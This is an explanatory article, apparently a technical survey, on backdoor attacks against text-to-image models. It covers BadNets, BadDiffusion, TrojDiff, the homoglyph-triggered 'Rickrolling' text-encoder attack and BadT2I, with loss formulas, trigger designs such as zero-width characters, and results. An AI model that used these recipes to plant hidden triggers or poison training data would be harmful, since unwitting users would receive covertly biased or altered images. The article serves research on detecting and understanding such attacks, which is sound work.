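# Backdoors that steer the content of text-to-image models

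## How image generators work and what a backdoor is

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL-E brought such models to wide public attention in January 2021, and in August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and retrain. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In an image generator, it changes what the picture shows. For example, a prompt for a dog yields a cat, a photograph comes out in black and white, or a boy at lunch appears in a Nike T-shirt. The content the attacker wants is called the target.

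Researchers first developed backdoors for classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to an input. Much of the vocabulary for backdoors comes from that work, as do some ways of measuring them that work poorly for images.

### The classifier backdoor

Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. They then check its accuracy on test images they have held back. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can pass this check. In a toy case with handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, the researchers trained a network to label the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was lit. Error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network. On digits with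 the bright pixel, the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time.

Their better-known example is a backdoored road-sign detector. It classified stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when they had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

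Let P(x) = 1 if the image x carries the trigger and P(x) = 0 otherwise. The backdoored network must meet the user's accuracy requirement on held-out images, and whenever P(x) = 1 it must return a label l(x) that differs from the honestly trained network's output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the exact label l(x).

A backdoored network can be thought of as two networks, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the sticker, with a switch at the end that selects the output. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, but training can find weights that make a single network do both jobs. In the road-sign detector, Gu and his co-authors found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

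All of this depends on each input to a classifier having a right answer, so that a backdoor shows up as a wrong one. Because of how an image generator works, there is no right answer to check its output against.

### From prompt to picture

Most current generators work on compressed versions of images rather than directly on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) separates compression from generation. An encoder E compresses an image x into a smaller grid of numbers, z = E(x), called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image in one pass. The set of all possible latents is the latent space. Most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail that the eye barely registers, so working on latents lets a generator use its computing power on what the picture contains.

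A text encoder, written τ, splits the prompt y into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Rombach and his co-authors trained τ together with the rest of the system. Later developers often use a ready-made text model and leave it frozen. The encoder is then a separate component, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in it without changing the rest of the system, as in early prompt-triggered attacks.

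The picture itself comes from the denoising network. During training, the system takes the latent z of a real image, mixes it with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on a time step t, and hands the network the mixture z_t. The network has to estimate the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated noise. E means the average over training images with their captions y, draws of noise, and time steps. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes part of it, and repeats this for some tens of steps before decoding the result. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

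Words enter the denoising network through cross-attention, the mechanism by which parts of the image draw on particular words of the prompt:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the half-finished image has a query, a row of Q. Each token has a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. The network computes queries by multiplying its image features by a learned matrix W_Q, and keys and values by multiplying the text encoder's output by learned matrices W_K and W_V. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one. The position then receives the sum of the tokens' values, multiplied by those weights. Where a dog is forming, most of the weight should fall on "dog". Someone who alters W_K or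 W_V can therefore change what "dog" contributes to the picture without changing the text encoder.

### Straight paths from noise to image

Several newer models replace noise prediction with flow matching: the network learns the velocity that carries noise to an image along a chosen path. The simplest path is a straight line, which Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, called rectified flow. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, brought it to large text-to-image models with Stable Diffusion 3. Write x₀ for the latent of a training image and ε, as before, for a draw of noise. The path between them is

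z_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

with t = 0 at the image and t = 1 at the noise. The velocity along this line, the rate at which z_t changes as t grows, is ε − x₀ at every point. So the network v_θ learns by least squares:

L = E ‖v_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − (ε − x₀)‖²

To generate, the system starts from noise at t = 1 and steps backwards along the predicted velocity until t = 0. On a perfectly straight path one step would do, and Liu and Gong did report high-quality results from a single step. Real learned paths bend somewhat, because lines between different images and different noise draws cross, and at a crossing the network can only predict an average. (Readers who go on to the literature should watch the clock. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, puts the noise at time 0 and the image at time 1, which flips the sign of the velocity.)

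The architecture also changed. In Esser et al.'s design, text and image have separate weights but share one attention operation, so information also flows from the partly generated image back to the text. An attack that edits one-way cross-attention therefore has no exact counterpart in this design.

For backdoors, the two losses are more alike than their formulas suggest. Esser and colleagues show that both belong to one family and differ mainly in how heavily they weight each time step. Neither loss defines a correct picture for a prompt. Both train the network to reproduce the range of images paired with a caption in the training data, which is a probability distribution p(x | y) over images x given the prompt y. The training pictures, including any an attacker has added, determine whatever the captions leave unspecified.

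### One prompt, many right answers

The prompt "a doctor reading a book" specifies a doctor, a book and the act of reading. It does not specify the room or the doctor's age, sex, skin colour and clothes. An image with any combination of these unspecified features is faithful to the prompt.

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 2. The trigger is the combination of "doctor" and "reading", and the target is a dark-skinned doctor. They wrote 300 varied test prompts, generated 20 images for each, and used a vision-language model to check each image for the target. They ran the same test on the clean model, which is the same network without the backdoor.

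| Trigger words in the prompt | Clean model: images with the target | Backdoored model: images with the target | Clean model: CLIPScore | Backdoored model: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.3% | 7.7% | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| One of the two (average) | 13.2% | 32.6% | 20.55 | 20.5 |
| Both | 18.2% | 80.8% | 20.2 | 20.1 |

A single picture of a dark-skinned doctor is weak evidence of a backdoor, since the clean model produces one in nearly every fifth image. Ten pictures can provide much stronger evidence. If the averages in the bottom row held for this prompt and each image were an independent draw, the backdoored model would produce eight or more such doctors out of ten about 70% of the time, while the clean model would do so roughly once in 26,000 tries. A user who asks for one picture and has no clean model for comparison therefore lacks the evidence to detect the backdoor.

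This gives the definition its shape. Let p(x | y) be the clean model's distribution, p̂(x | y) the backdoored model's, and let P(y) = 1 when the prompt contains the trigger. Then a generative backdoor satisfies

p̂(x | y) ≈ p(x | y) when P(y) = 0

p̂(x | y) ≈ q(x | y) when P(y) = 1

where q is a distribution of the attacker's choosing. If the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, P looks at the noise instead of the prompt. There is no agreed threshold for "≈", and the middle row of the table shows that it can be loose: one trigger word alone more than doubled the share of images with the target.

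The attacker can choose q in many ways. q may put all its weight on one fixed picture. It may equal p(x | y′), the clean model's output for a rewritten prompt y′ that has "cat" in place of "dog". Or it may keep everything the prompt asks for and change only the proportions of an unspecified feature, as with the doctors. In that last case, the clean model could have produced any picture that the backdoored model produces, so inspecting one image will not reveal a fault. *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes five types of target (fixed image, patch, added object, replaced object, added style), whereas attacks on classifiers have one. According to *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), the classifier recipe transfers poorly to generators partly because a trigger that gives the same output for many different prompts is easy to spot.

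In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also write the attacker's aim as a single loss. One term pulls the output for triggered prompts towards the target, another does the same for triggered noise, and a utility term penalises any difference between the pictures that the backdoored and clean models make from the same ordinary prompt and noise. The utility term is stricter than the definition above, because two models could match in distribution and still give different pictures for each draw of noise.

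### What the measures catch and miss

Attack success rate is the share of triggered generations that show the target. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) uses this definition and, like most studies, has an automatic classifier judge each image. The rate doesn't account for how often the clean model would show the target anyway. Two of the backdoors that Naseh and his co-authors built in a larger version of Stable Diffusion had almost the same success rate on triggered prompts. One made a Chinese person who is eating look old (68.8%), and the other made a professor in a "cinematic" image female (68.5%). The clean model already showed an old person in 43.9% of such images, but a female professor in only 8.6%, so the second backdoor changed the output much more.

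An attack's measured success rate also depends on which model evaluates the images. When Lin and her co-authors tested attacks that turn dogs into cats, one scored 24.8% with a standard image classifier and 40.3% with GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model. An image can also show the attack's target but lose the rest of what the prompt described. One attack on the text encoder scored above 95% with both evaluators but preserved only 5.5% of the prompts' remaining content, according to a measure Lin and colleagues introduced called the preservation success rate. It was the best attack in the comparison by the usual measure, but it would be among the easiest for a user to notice.

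A backdoor can also activate when it should not. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a false trigger rate, the probability that an incomplete trigger activates the backdoor, but few headline figures are accompanied by this rate.

The bias rate is the share of generations that show a given feature. Researchers measure it in both the clean and the backdoored model, which provides the missing baseline. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses "bias" to mean a measured skew in outputs, with no claim about what the right proportions would be. Clean models have many such skews, so the attack's effect is the gap between the two rates, which is 62.6 percentage points in the doctor case.

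The bias rate still depends on the choice of prompts. With the fixed prompt "a photo of a doctor reading a book" and 1,000 draws of noise, every image showed the target. With 300 varied prompts, the rate was 80.8%, as shown in the table. The varied test is the better guide to ordinary use. The automatic judge agreed fairly well with people when Naseh and colleagues compared them on 500 images from two of their attacks. For skin colour, people found the target in 89.0% of images and the judge in 87.4%. For an added object, both found it in 73.4%, but they disagreed on nearly one image in ten, so the errors had cancelled out. Attackers do not always want a higher rate, since users are more likely to notice a feature that appears every time.

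CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. It relies on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images with their captions, which turns an image into a vector v and a text into a vector c. In the notation of *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025),

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Backdoor studies usually print the plain cosine times 100, hence the values around 20 in the table. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the measure to grade image captions, and there it agreed with human judgement better than older metrics did. For backdoors that shift unspecified features it is close to useless as an alarm. A dark-skinned doctor with a book matches the prompt as well as any other doctor with a book, and the score moved from 20.2 to 20.1 while the share of images with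 the target more than quadrupled. Readers also need to check which text a study compares with the image. Against the attacker's target prompt, a high score means that the attack worked. Against the user's own prompt, it means that the model still does its job.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a pretrained image classifier, takes the features from a late layer, and compares their means μ and covariances Σ (r for real, g for generated):

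FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same means and covariances would score zero. Researchers usually compute FID on ordinary captions, so a good value shows that the model still makes decent pictures without the trigger, which is also true of a model with a working backdoor. FID is computed without the prompt and compares generated images with real photographs, so it does not directly measure whether a model has drifted from its clean version.

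### Who plants a backdoor, and who sets it off

A model's supplier has more freedom than any other attacker. Gu and his co-authors described two such attackers, a contractor who trains a network for a client and someone who uploads a finished network to a public repository for others to adapt. Both can change the data, the training procedure or the weights. Uploading to a repository is well suited to attacking image generators, because hobbyists and companies routinely download a base model or a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further on a smaller set of data. Naseh and his co-authors add a third attacker, a company that deliberately biases the output of its own image service, where customers never see the weights.

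An insider at an honest developer can place altered examples in the training or fine-tuning data, which is called data poisoning. An outsider can attempt the same by publishing captioned pictures on the web and hoping that a developer collects them. The outsider is the weakest of these attackers because they control neither the training nor the rest of the data, and they may never learn whether their pictures were included.

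Somebody then has to supply the trigger. In the stop sign example, the attacker did this by putting a sticker on the sign. Some image backdoors also depend on the attacker. If the trigger is an odd character that nobody types by accident, the attacker enters it, for example to get offensive pictures past a safety filter. If the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, the attacker needs control over the software that draws the noise, since users do not normally choose it. But a trigger can also be ordinary language. Someone who needs an illustration of a doctor reading types those words, sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists, and shares the picture with people who know even less about how it was made. With such a trigger, the attacker needs no access to the model after planting the backdoor, but gives up control over when it fires and for whom.

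## The first backdoors in image generators, 2022 to early 2023

A backdoor in a classifier changes the label it outputs, but image generators don't output labels, so in the first attacks on diffusion models the trigger had to change something else. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (November 2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion so that a single unusual character in a prompt could change the whole picture. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (December 2022), Chou, Chen and Ho worked with models that take no prompt. They put the trigger in the starting noise and retrained the denoising network.

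The text-encoder attack is more relevant to people who type prompts. The noise attacks, which built on older work, show what is needed to give a denoising network a second behaviour.

### A second route from noise to picture

Before diffusion models, many image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. It trains against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, used a changed value in that list of numbers as the trigger, and added a second discriminator to make the triggered pictures resemble a set the attacker had chosen. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to a finished generator, including the large model StyleGAN, with far less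 computing than training one takes.

The GAN method can't be applied directly to diffusion models. A GAN's training links each list of random numbers to a finished picture, so the attacker can train it to produce a different picture when the list contains a trigger. Chen, Song and Li (2023) point out in *TrojDiff* that a diffusion model's training loss never pairs a starting noise with a finished picture. The network only learns to estimate the noise in partly noised images. The attacker therefore has to define a second process for turning pictures into noise, and train the network to reverse both.

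Both noise attacks used denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPMs), an early type of diffusion model. The ones they attacked work directly on pixels and take no prompt. The normal route is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is a training image, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the time step t grows. The route starts at the image and ends at pure noise. Chou and colleagues' method, BadDiffusion, adds this one:

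x′_t = √ᾱ_t · x* + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x* is the target picture, and r is an ordinary training image with the trigger pasted onto it. This route starts at the target and ends at r + ε, which is noise with the trigger showing through. Ordinary images keep the ordinary loss. On the added route the loss is

‖ε + c_t · r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate, as before, and c_t is a positive number that depends only on the noise schedule. The one change is the extra term c_t · r. It trains the network to count the trigger as part of the noise. The usual generation procedure subtracts whatever the network estimates to be noise, so it removes the trigger bit by bit along with the real noise and arrives at the target. The attacker changes only the starting noise, and the rest of the generation software stays as it was.

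### How well BadDiffusion worked

Chou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces at 256 × 256 pixels. They measured success by the mean squared error between the generated picture and the target, averaged over 10,000 triggered draws. An error of zero means a perfect copy. These are their CIFAR-10 results with a picture of a hat as the target:

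| Share of training images altered | Grey-box trigger: error | Grey-box trigger: FID without trigger | Stop-sign trigger: error | Stop-sign trigger: FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 8.53 | 0.080 | 8.32 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 8.81 | 0.0043 | 7.57 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 8.89 | 0.0005 | 8.17 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 7.77 |
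| 90% | 0.00001 | 19.09 | 0.000003 | 7.77 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that altering 5% of the images is enough in most settings, but their results better support 10%. Across the ten combinations of trigger and target that they tried, the error at 5% was still between 30% and 68% of the clean model's. At 10% it was below 7% of the clean model's in every case. Because the error is an average, the 5% results also don't distinguish between every picture being half wrong and half the pictures being completely wrong. On the face model, where the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a cat, the error was 0.003 with 20% of the images altered, against 0.385 for the clean model.

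In the FID columns, the backdoored models seem to produce better ordinary pictures than the clean model, probably because they had further training on CIFAR-10 and the clean model had not. A fair comparison would give the clean model the same further training without the altered images. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.59 for such a model and call it better than the original's 14.83, although a lower FID is better. Either the scores or the description must be wrong, so it is hard to know how much the backdoor reduced picture quality. Quality did fall in extreme cases, such as when FID rose to 55.42 with the grey box as trigger, a different target and 90% of the images altered.

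BadDiffusion was also sensitive to the choice of sampler. Its extra loss term fits the standard DDPM sampler, which takes many small steps. Chou and colleagues also tried their backdoored models with some faster samplers, which work differently. In one test, where the target was the stop sign itself and 10% of the images were altered, the error was 0.009 under the standard sampler and 0.128 under a faster one called DDIM. The clean model's error was 0.148, so changing the sampler removed most of the backdoor's effect. Lin and colleagues describe a follow-up, VillanDiffusion, that extends the method to various samplers and to models that take prompts.

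Chou and colleagues found a second weakness in the attack by accident. At each step, the sampler can estimate the finished image and clip its pixel values to the valid range. When they did this with the grey-box trigger and 20% of images altered, the error in reproducing the hat, the attack's target image, rose from 0.00001 to 0.109, while FID barely changed (8.89 to 8.90). They suspect that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the process to its normal route, but they left the mechanism for later work and warned that stronger attacks might still work despite clipping. A detection method from classifier research, which disturbs the network's weights to recover the hidden target, was less effective, and its results changed sharply with small changes in its settings.

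### From one picture to a whole class

BadDiffusion sends every triggered draw to the same picture. Chen and colleagues generalised the target to a distribution, so that different draws of triggered noise can give different pictures. Their second route is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀* + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (μ + γε), with μ = (1 − γ)δ

where x₀* is a picture drawn from the target distribution, δ is the trigger image (Hello Kitty in their experiments), and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness is left in the triggered noise. In another version the trigger is a white square in one corner of the noise, and everything outside the square stays random.

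Only the leftover randomness distinguishes one triggered draw from the next. When the trigger image dominated the noise, traces of it survived in the finished pictures. Similarly, on a smaller scale, when the corner square contained no noise, a grey patch stayed in the corner of the output because the network could not turn identical pixels into varied ones. When the trigger image was very faint, the network had difficulty distinguishing triggered noise from ordinary noise, and the success rate fell to about 80%.

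BadDiffusion trains the network to estimate the noise and the trigger together. In TrojDiff, the network still estimates only the noise, ε, and a modified sampling procedure subtracts the trigger, whose form the attacker knows. Activating a TrojDiff backdoor therefore requires special sampling software as well as special noise. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the two methods as concurrent and identifies their key difference as the triggered noise at which each method's added diffusion process ends. TrojDiff also uses a separate schedule to add the trigger, whereas BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

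Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target. The first was a class the model already knew, which was horses for a CIFAR-10 model and smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths for a model of celebrity faces. The second was handwritten eights, a class neither model had seen. The third was a single picture of Mickey Mouse. For the classes, they report the share of triggered pictures that a classifier assigned to the target, and for Mickey Mouse, the mean squared error. The results in the table are averages over the two triggers.

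| Target | CIFAR-10: target reached | CIFAR-10: FID without trigger | Faces: target reached | Faces: FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model, same further training) | – | 4.60 | – | 5.88 |
| Class the model knows | 84.7% | 4.72 | 94.7% | 5.65 |
| Class the model does not know | 99.6% | 4.80 | 99.5% | 5.55 |
| One fixed picture | error 0.00001 | 4.61 | error 0.0001 | 5.80 |

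The clean model in this table had the same further training as the backdoored ones, so their FID scores can be compared fairly. The backdoor worsened FID by at most 0.20 points on average. These scores can't be compared with BadDiffusion's because the two groups generated different numbers of images. TrojDiff also worked with DDIM sampling, for which Chen and colleagues developed a separate triggered procedure. When the target was a horse, 84.4% of triggered pictures showed one, and when it was a handwritten eight, 98.2% did.

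The attack's lowest score, 84.7% on horses, is close to the most that could be expected even of a perfect attack, because the classifier recognised only 90.0% of real horse photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a faithful clean model should produce a horse in about one picture in ten. On faces, the classifier recognised 89.6% of real test photographs of the target class and placed a larger share of the triggered pictures in that class.

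Like the doctor example, the horse backdoor only changes how often a subject appears, so no single image of a horse reveals it. A single handwritten eight does reveal an attack, because it looks out of place among the model's usual images of things like aeroplanes and frogs.

These small models produced random pictures of a fixed kind, and users could not choose what a picture showed. The idea of a second route still generalized, and *TrojFlow* (Qi and Xu, 2024) later applied it to flow matching.

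### One character in the prompt

"Rickrolling the Artist: Injecting Backdoors into Text Encoders for Text-to-Image Synthesis", by Struppek and his co-authors, changes only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which comes from CLIP. The denoising network is unchanged, but it draws Rick Astley if the encoder's output describes him. (The title refers to an internet prank that sends people unexpectedly to one of his music videos.) In the paper's main example, the prompt asks for a boat on a lake, and the trigger is a Cyrillic о in place of a Latin one. The letters look the same on screen, but computers store them as different characters, so the encoder can treat them differently.

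The method uses two copies of the encoder. The teacher, written τ as before, keeps its original weights. The student, τ̂, starts out identical and then learns from the teacher. Let v⁺ be the prompt v with the trigger inserted, y* the text that the attacker wants the encoder to act on, and d a measure of the distance between two encodings. The backdoor loss is

L_backdoor = average over v of d(τ(y*), τ̂(v⁺))

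This pulls the student's encoding of a triggered prompt towards the teacher's encoding of the target text. A second loss covers ordinary prompts w:

L_utility = average over w of d(τ(w), τ̂(w))

The utility loss, L_utility, keeps the student's encoding of an ordinary prompt close to the teacher's. Training minimises L_utility + β · L_backdoor, where β sets the balance between preserving ordinary behaviour and adding the backdoor. Training uses no images. The teacher's encoding of any text can serve as a training target, so the attacker can choose any content that words can describe and Stable Diffusion can draw. Struppek and colleagues needed less than two minutes to add one backdoor.

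The attack can have two effects, depending on y*. In a target prompt attack, y* is the same for every prompt, for example "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The encoder's output then represents that sentence whatever the user wrote, so the boat no longer appears in the picture. In a target attribute attack, y* is the user's own prompt with an attribute replacing the word that contains the trigger. If the attribute is "black and white photo", the picture shows the same subject in black and white. Under the earlier definition, both attacks aim to make the triggered output equal p(x | y*), the clean model's output for a different prompt.

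### How much of the old encoder survives

For the target prompt attack, Struppek and colleagues built five backdoored encoders, each with a different target. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for encodings that point in the same direction. They computed FID on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They also paired each encoder with CLIP's unaltered image encoder to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images.

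| Text encoder | Triggered prompt: similarity to target prompt | Ordinary prompt: similarity to its old encoding | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Backdoored | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Backdoored, trained without the utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

The utility loss keeps the encoding of ordinary prompts almost unchanged. Without it, as the bottom row shows, the encoder learns the backdoor almost perfectly but loses nearly everything else it had learned. Even with the utility loss, FID rises slightly, from 17.05 to 17.54, but the backdoor is probably not the cause, since the same training without the backdoor loss gave 17.68. These figures are averages over thousands of captions, so they could hide damage to a few particular words.

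By CLIPScore, adding one foreign letter to a prompt about something else worked about as well as typing the target prompt. Struppek and colleagues scored images from triggered prompts against the target prompts, and the average was 30.8. Images that the clean model generated from target prompts averaged 30.3, but over 35 target prompts instead of five, so the small difference means nothing. With the backdoor loss switched off, the trigger had little effect and the score was 15.7.

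The evidence for the target attribute attack is thinner. Struppek and colleagues report no success rate, arguing that it describes a backdoor in a generator poorly. They compare images with the target prompt only for the attack that replaces the whole prompt. For attributes, they report similarities between encodings and show example pictures, in which a portrait takes on the style of Van Gogh or a man gains a hat. The examples are persuasive evidence that the attack can work, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers report that they could not force every attribute onto well-known people such as the actor Steve Carell, and suggest that a very distinctive appearance is harder to change.

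The target prompt attack sometimes left parts of the original prompt in the picture, especially when the trigger was in an extra keyword rather than the main description. Some prompts needed more than one altered letter to remove every trace of the original. Long, ornate target prompts also gave a poorer match between encodings, although the pictures still followed them.

Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own trigger character. As they added more target prompt backdoors, the triggered encodings matched their targets less closely, and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly. Adding more target attribute backdoors hardly changed these measures. This may be because a target prompt backdoor has to move every possible sentence to one point, which is a bigger change to the encoder than replacing a word, as a target attribute backdoor does.

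An altered encoder's backdoors also work in other software that uses it. The researchers put an encoder with 32 target prompt backdoors in a search tool for LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and searched for an oil painting of a boat on a lake. They changed only the trigger character between searches, and the tool returned images close to the corresponding target prompts.

The people who run a model can also use this method to try to prevent explicit pictures. If the triggers are words associated with nudity and the target is an empty string, the encoder stops passing those words on. Struppek and colleagues show examples in which this works, but they also found that a prompt about taking a shower, which contains none of the trigger words, can still produce nudity.

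### What the attacker has to control

In the noise attacks, the attacker trains or retrains the whole denoising network and publishes the result. Chou and colleagues imagine a user who downloads the model, checks that its FID is as good as advertised, and starts generating. The backdoor never activates for this user, because ordinary noise does not contain a trigger such as a stop sign or a picture of Hello Kitty.

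This limitation is hard to design away. Rawat and colleagues explain why with an argument about GANs that applies to any generator that starts from random numbers. The argument assumes that the target pictures lie entirely outside what the model normally produces, so it does not cover targets such as the horses. If ordinary noise had some chance of containing the trigger, users would occasionally see the target, and the backdoored model would no longer match the clean one. A perfectly hidden backdoor of this kind must therefore have a trigger with zero probability under normal sampling, so nobody sets it off by accident.

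Rawat and colleagues list degrees of control an attacker may have over the noise, from choosing all the random numbers, which an insider might manage, to knowing the seed from which the software generates them, to having no control. They argue that even an attacker with no control can do harm, because a company that discovers its generator can produce illegal pictures would probably shut it down and examine everything made with it, even if it had never produced one.

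Image repair is an exception because a model that fills in damaged parts of a picture starts from an image that somebody supplies, and that image can contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues tested this with blurred and partly erased pictures. Their backdoored model repaired pictures without the trigger and returned the target image when the trigger was present. An attacker could therefore set off the backdoor by submitting a picture, without access to the software that runs the model.

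The text-encoder attack requires much less. Struppek and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy of the public, clean encoder and a modest collection of sentences. The attacker needs no images, no access to the original training data and no knowledge of the system that will use the encoder. Developers usually leave CLIP's encoder frozen, so the backdoor rarely has to survive further training. The attacker must, however, persuade someone to install the altered encoder, for instance by publishing it under a name that resembles a trusted one.

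After that, one character in a prompt is enough to set off the backdoor. People copy prompts from websites and use tools that rewrite them, so a prompt that seems harmless can contain a foreign letter that the user can't tell from a Latin one. Struppek and colleagues note that an automatic scan for non-Latin characters might catch look-alike letters but would probably miss triggers such as emojis and acronyms.

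Struppek and colleagues also tried an ordinary word as the trigger. In one set of examples, the altered encoder encodes "male" as "male" plus another attribute, so a prompt for a male person produces a man with a feature that was not in the prompt. They show only example pictures and do not report how often the added feature appeared or how often the clean model would have drawn it anyway.

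## Changing objects and styles on cue, 2023 to 2024

The altered text encoder of 2022 could change an image's style and keep its subject, but it worked by giving the denoising network a different description, so it could add only what words can describe. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) instead retrained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and left the encoder unchanged. Its method, BadT2I, changes one part of the picture when the trigger is present and keeps the rest. For example, a prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella produces a cat sitting in the umbrella when the trigger is added.

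In most of the experiments, the trigger was a zero-width space, a character that users can't see but the text encoder still processes. It has no meaning of its own that might disturb the picture.

### Patch, object and style

BadT2I has three kinds of backdoor. The pixel backdoor puts a fixed patch over a sixteenth of the picture, in the upper left corner. The object backdoor replaces dogs with cats, or motorbikes with bicycles. The style backdoor turns the picture into a black-and-white photo, a watercolour or an oil painting.

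For the patch, the loss is

L_pixel = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y⁺)) − ε‖²

where z_t is the noised latent of a training picture that contains the patch, and y⁺ is the picture's caption with the trigger added. This is the ordinary training loss. The network learns that captions with the trigger go with pictures that have the patch, just as it once learned that "dog" goes with pictures of dogs.

For objects and styles, the network learns from a frozen copy of the clean denoising network, written ε̂. The object loss is

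L_object = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y⁺_dog)) − ε̂(z_t, t, τ(y_cat))‖²

Here z_t comes from a picture of a cat, y_cat is its caption, and y⁺_dog is the same caption with "dog" in place of "cat" and the trigger added. The loss trains the network to estimate the same noise for the triggered dog caption as the clean copy estimates for the cat caption. The two captions differ only in the animal and the trigger, so the loss doesn't train the network to change the umbrella. The style loss works the same way, except that the clean copy receives the original caption followed by a phrase such as "watercolor painting".

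Like the target attribute attack on the text encoder, the object and style backdoors train the model to bring its output for a triggered prompt closer to the clean model's output for a rewritten prompt. BadT2I compares noise estimates instead of text encodings, so it can also make the model generate a patch that no prompt could specify exactly.

A second loss protects ordinary prompts:

L_reg = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε̂(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

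This regularization loss plays the same role for the denoising network as the utility loss did for the text encoder. Training minimises λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_reg, where λ sets the balance between the two losses. In tests with the patch, Zhai and colleagues found that training with L_reg gave both a better FID and a closer match to the patch than mixing altered pictures into the training data.

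### How often BadT2I worked

| Target | Attack success rate | FID without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: line-drawn smile | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
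| Style: oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The patches worked much more reliably than the other targets, and the network needed only a quarter as much training to learn them. This is probably because a patch has the same pixels in the same place every time, while a cat has to fit the pose, light and setting of each new picture. FID hardly changed for any target. Zhai and colleagues also put a patch, an object and a style backdoor into one model, each with its own trigger. The success rates were 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9%, close to those of the separate backdoors.

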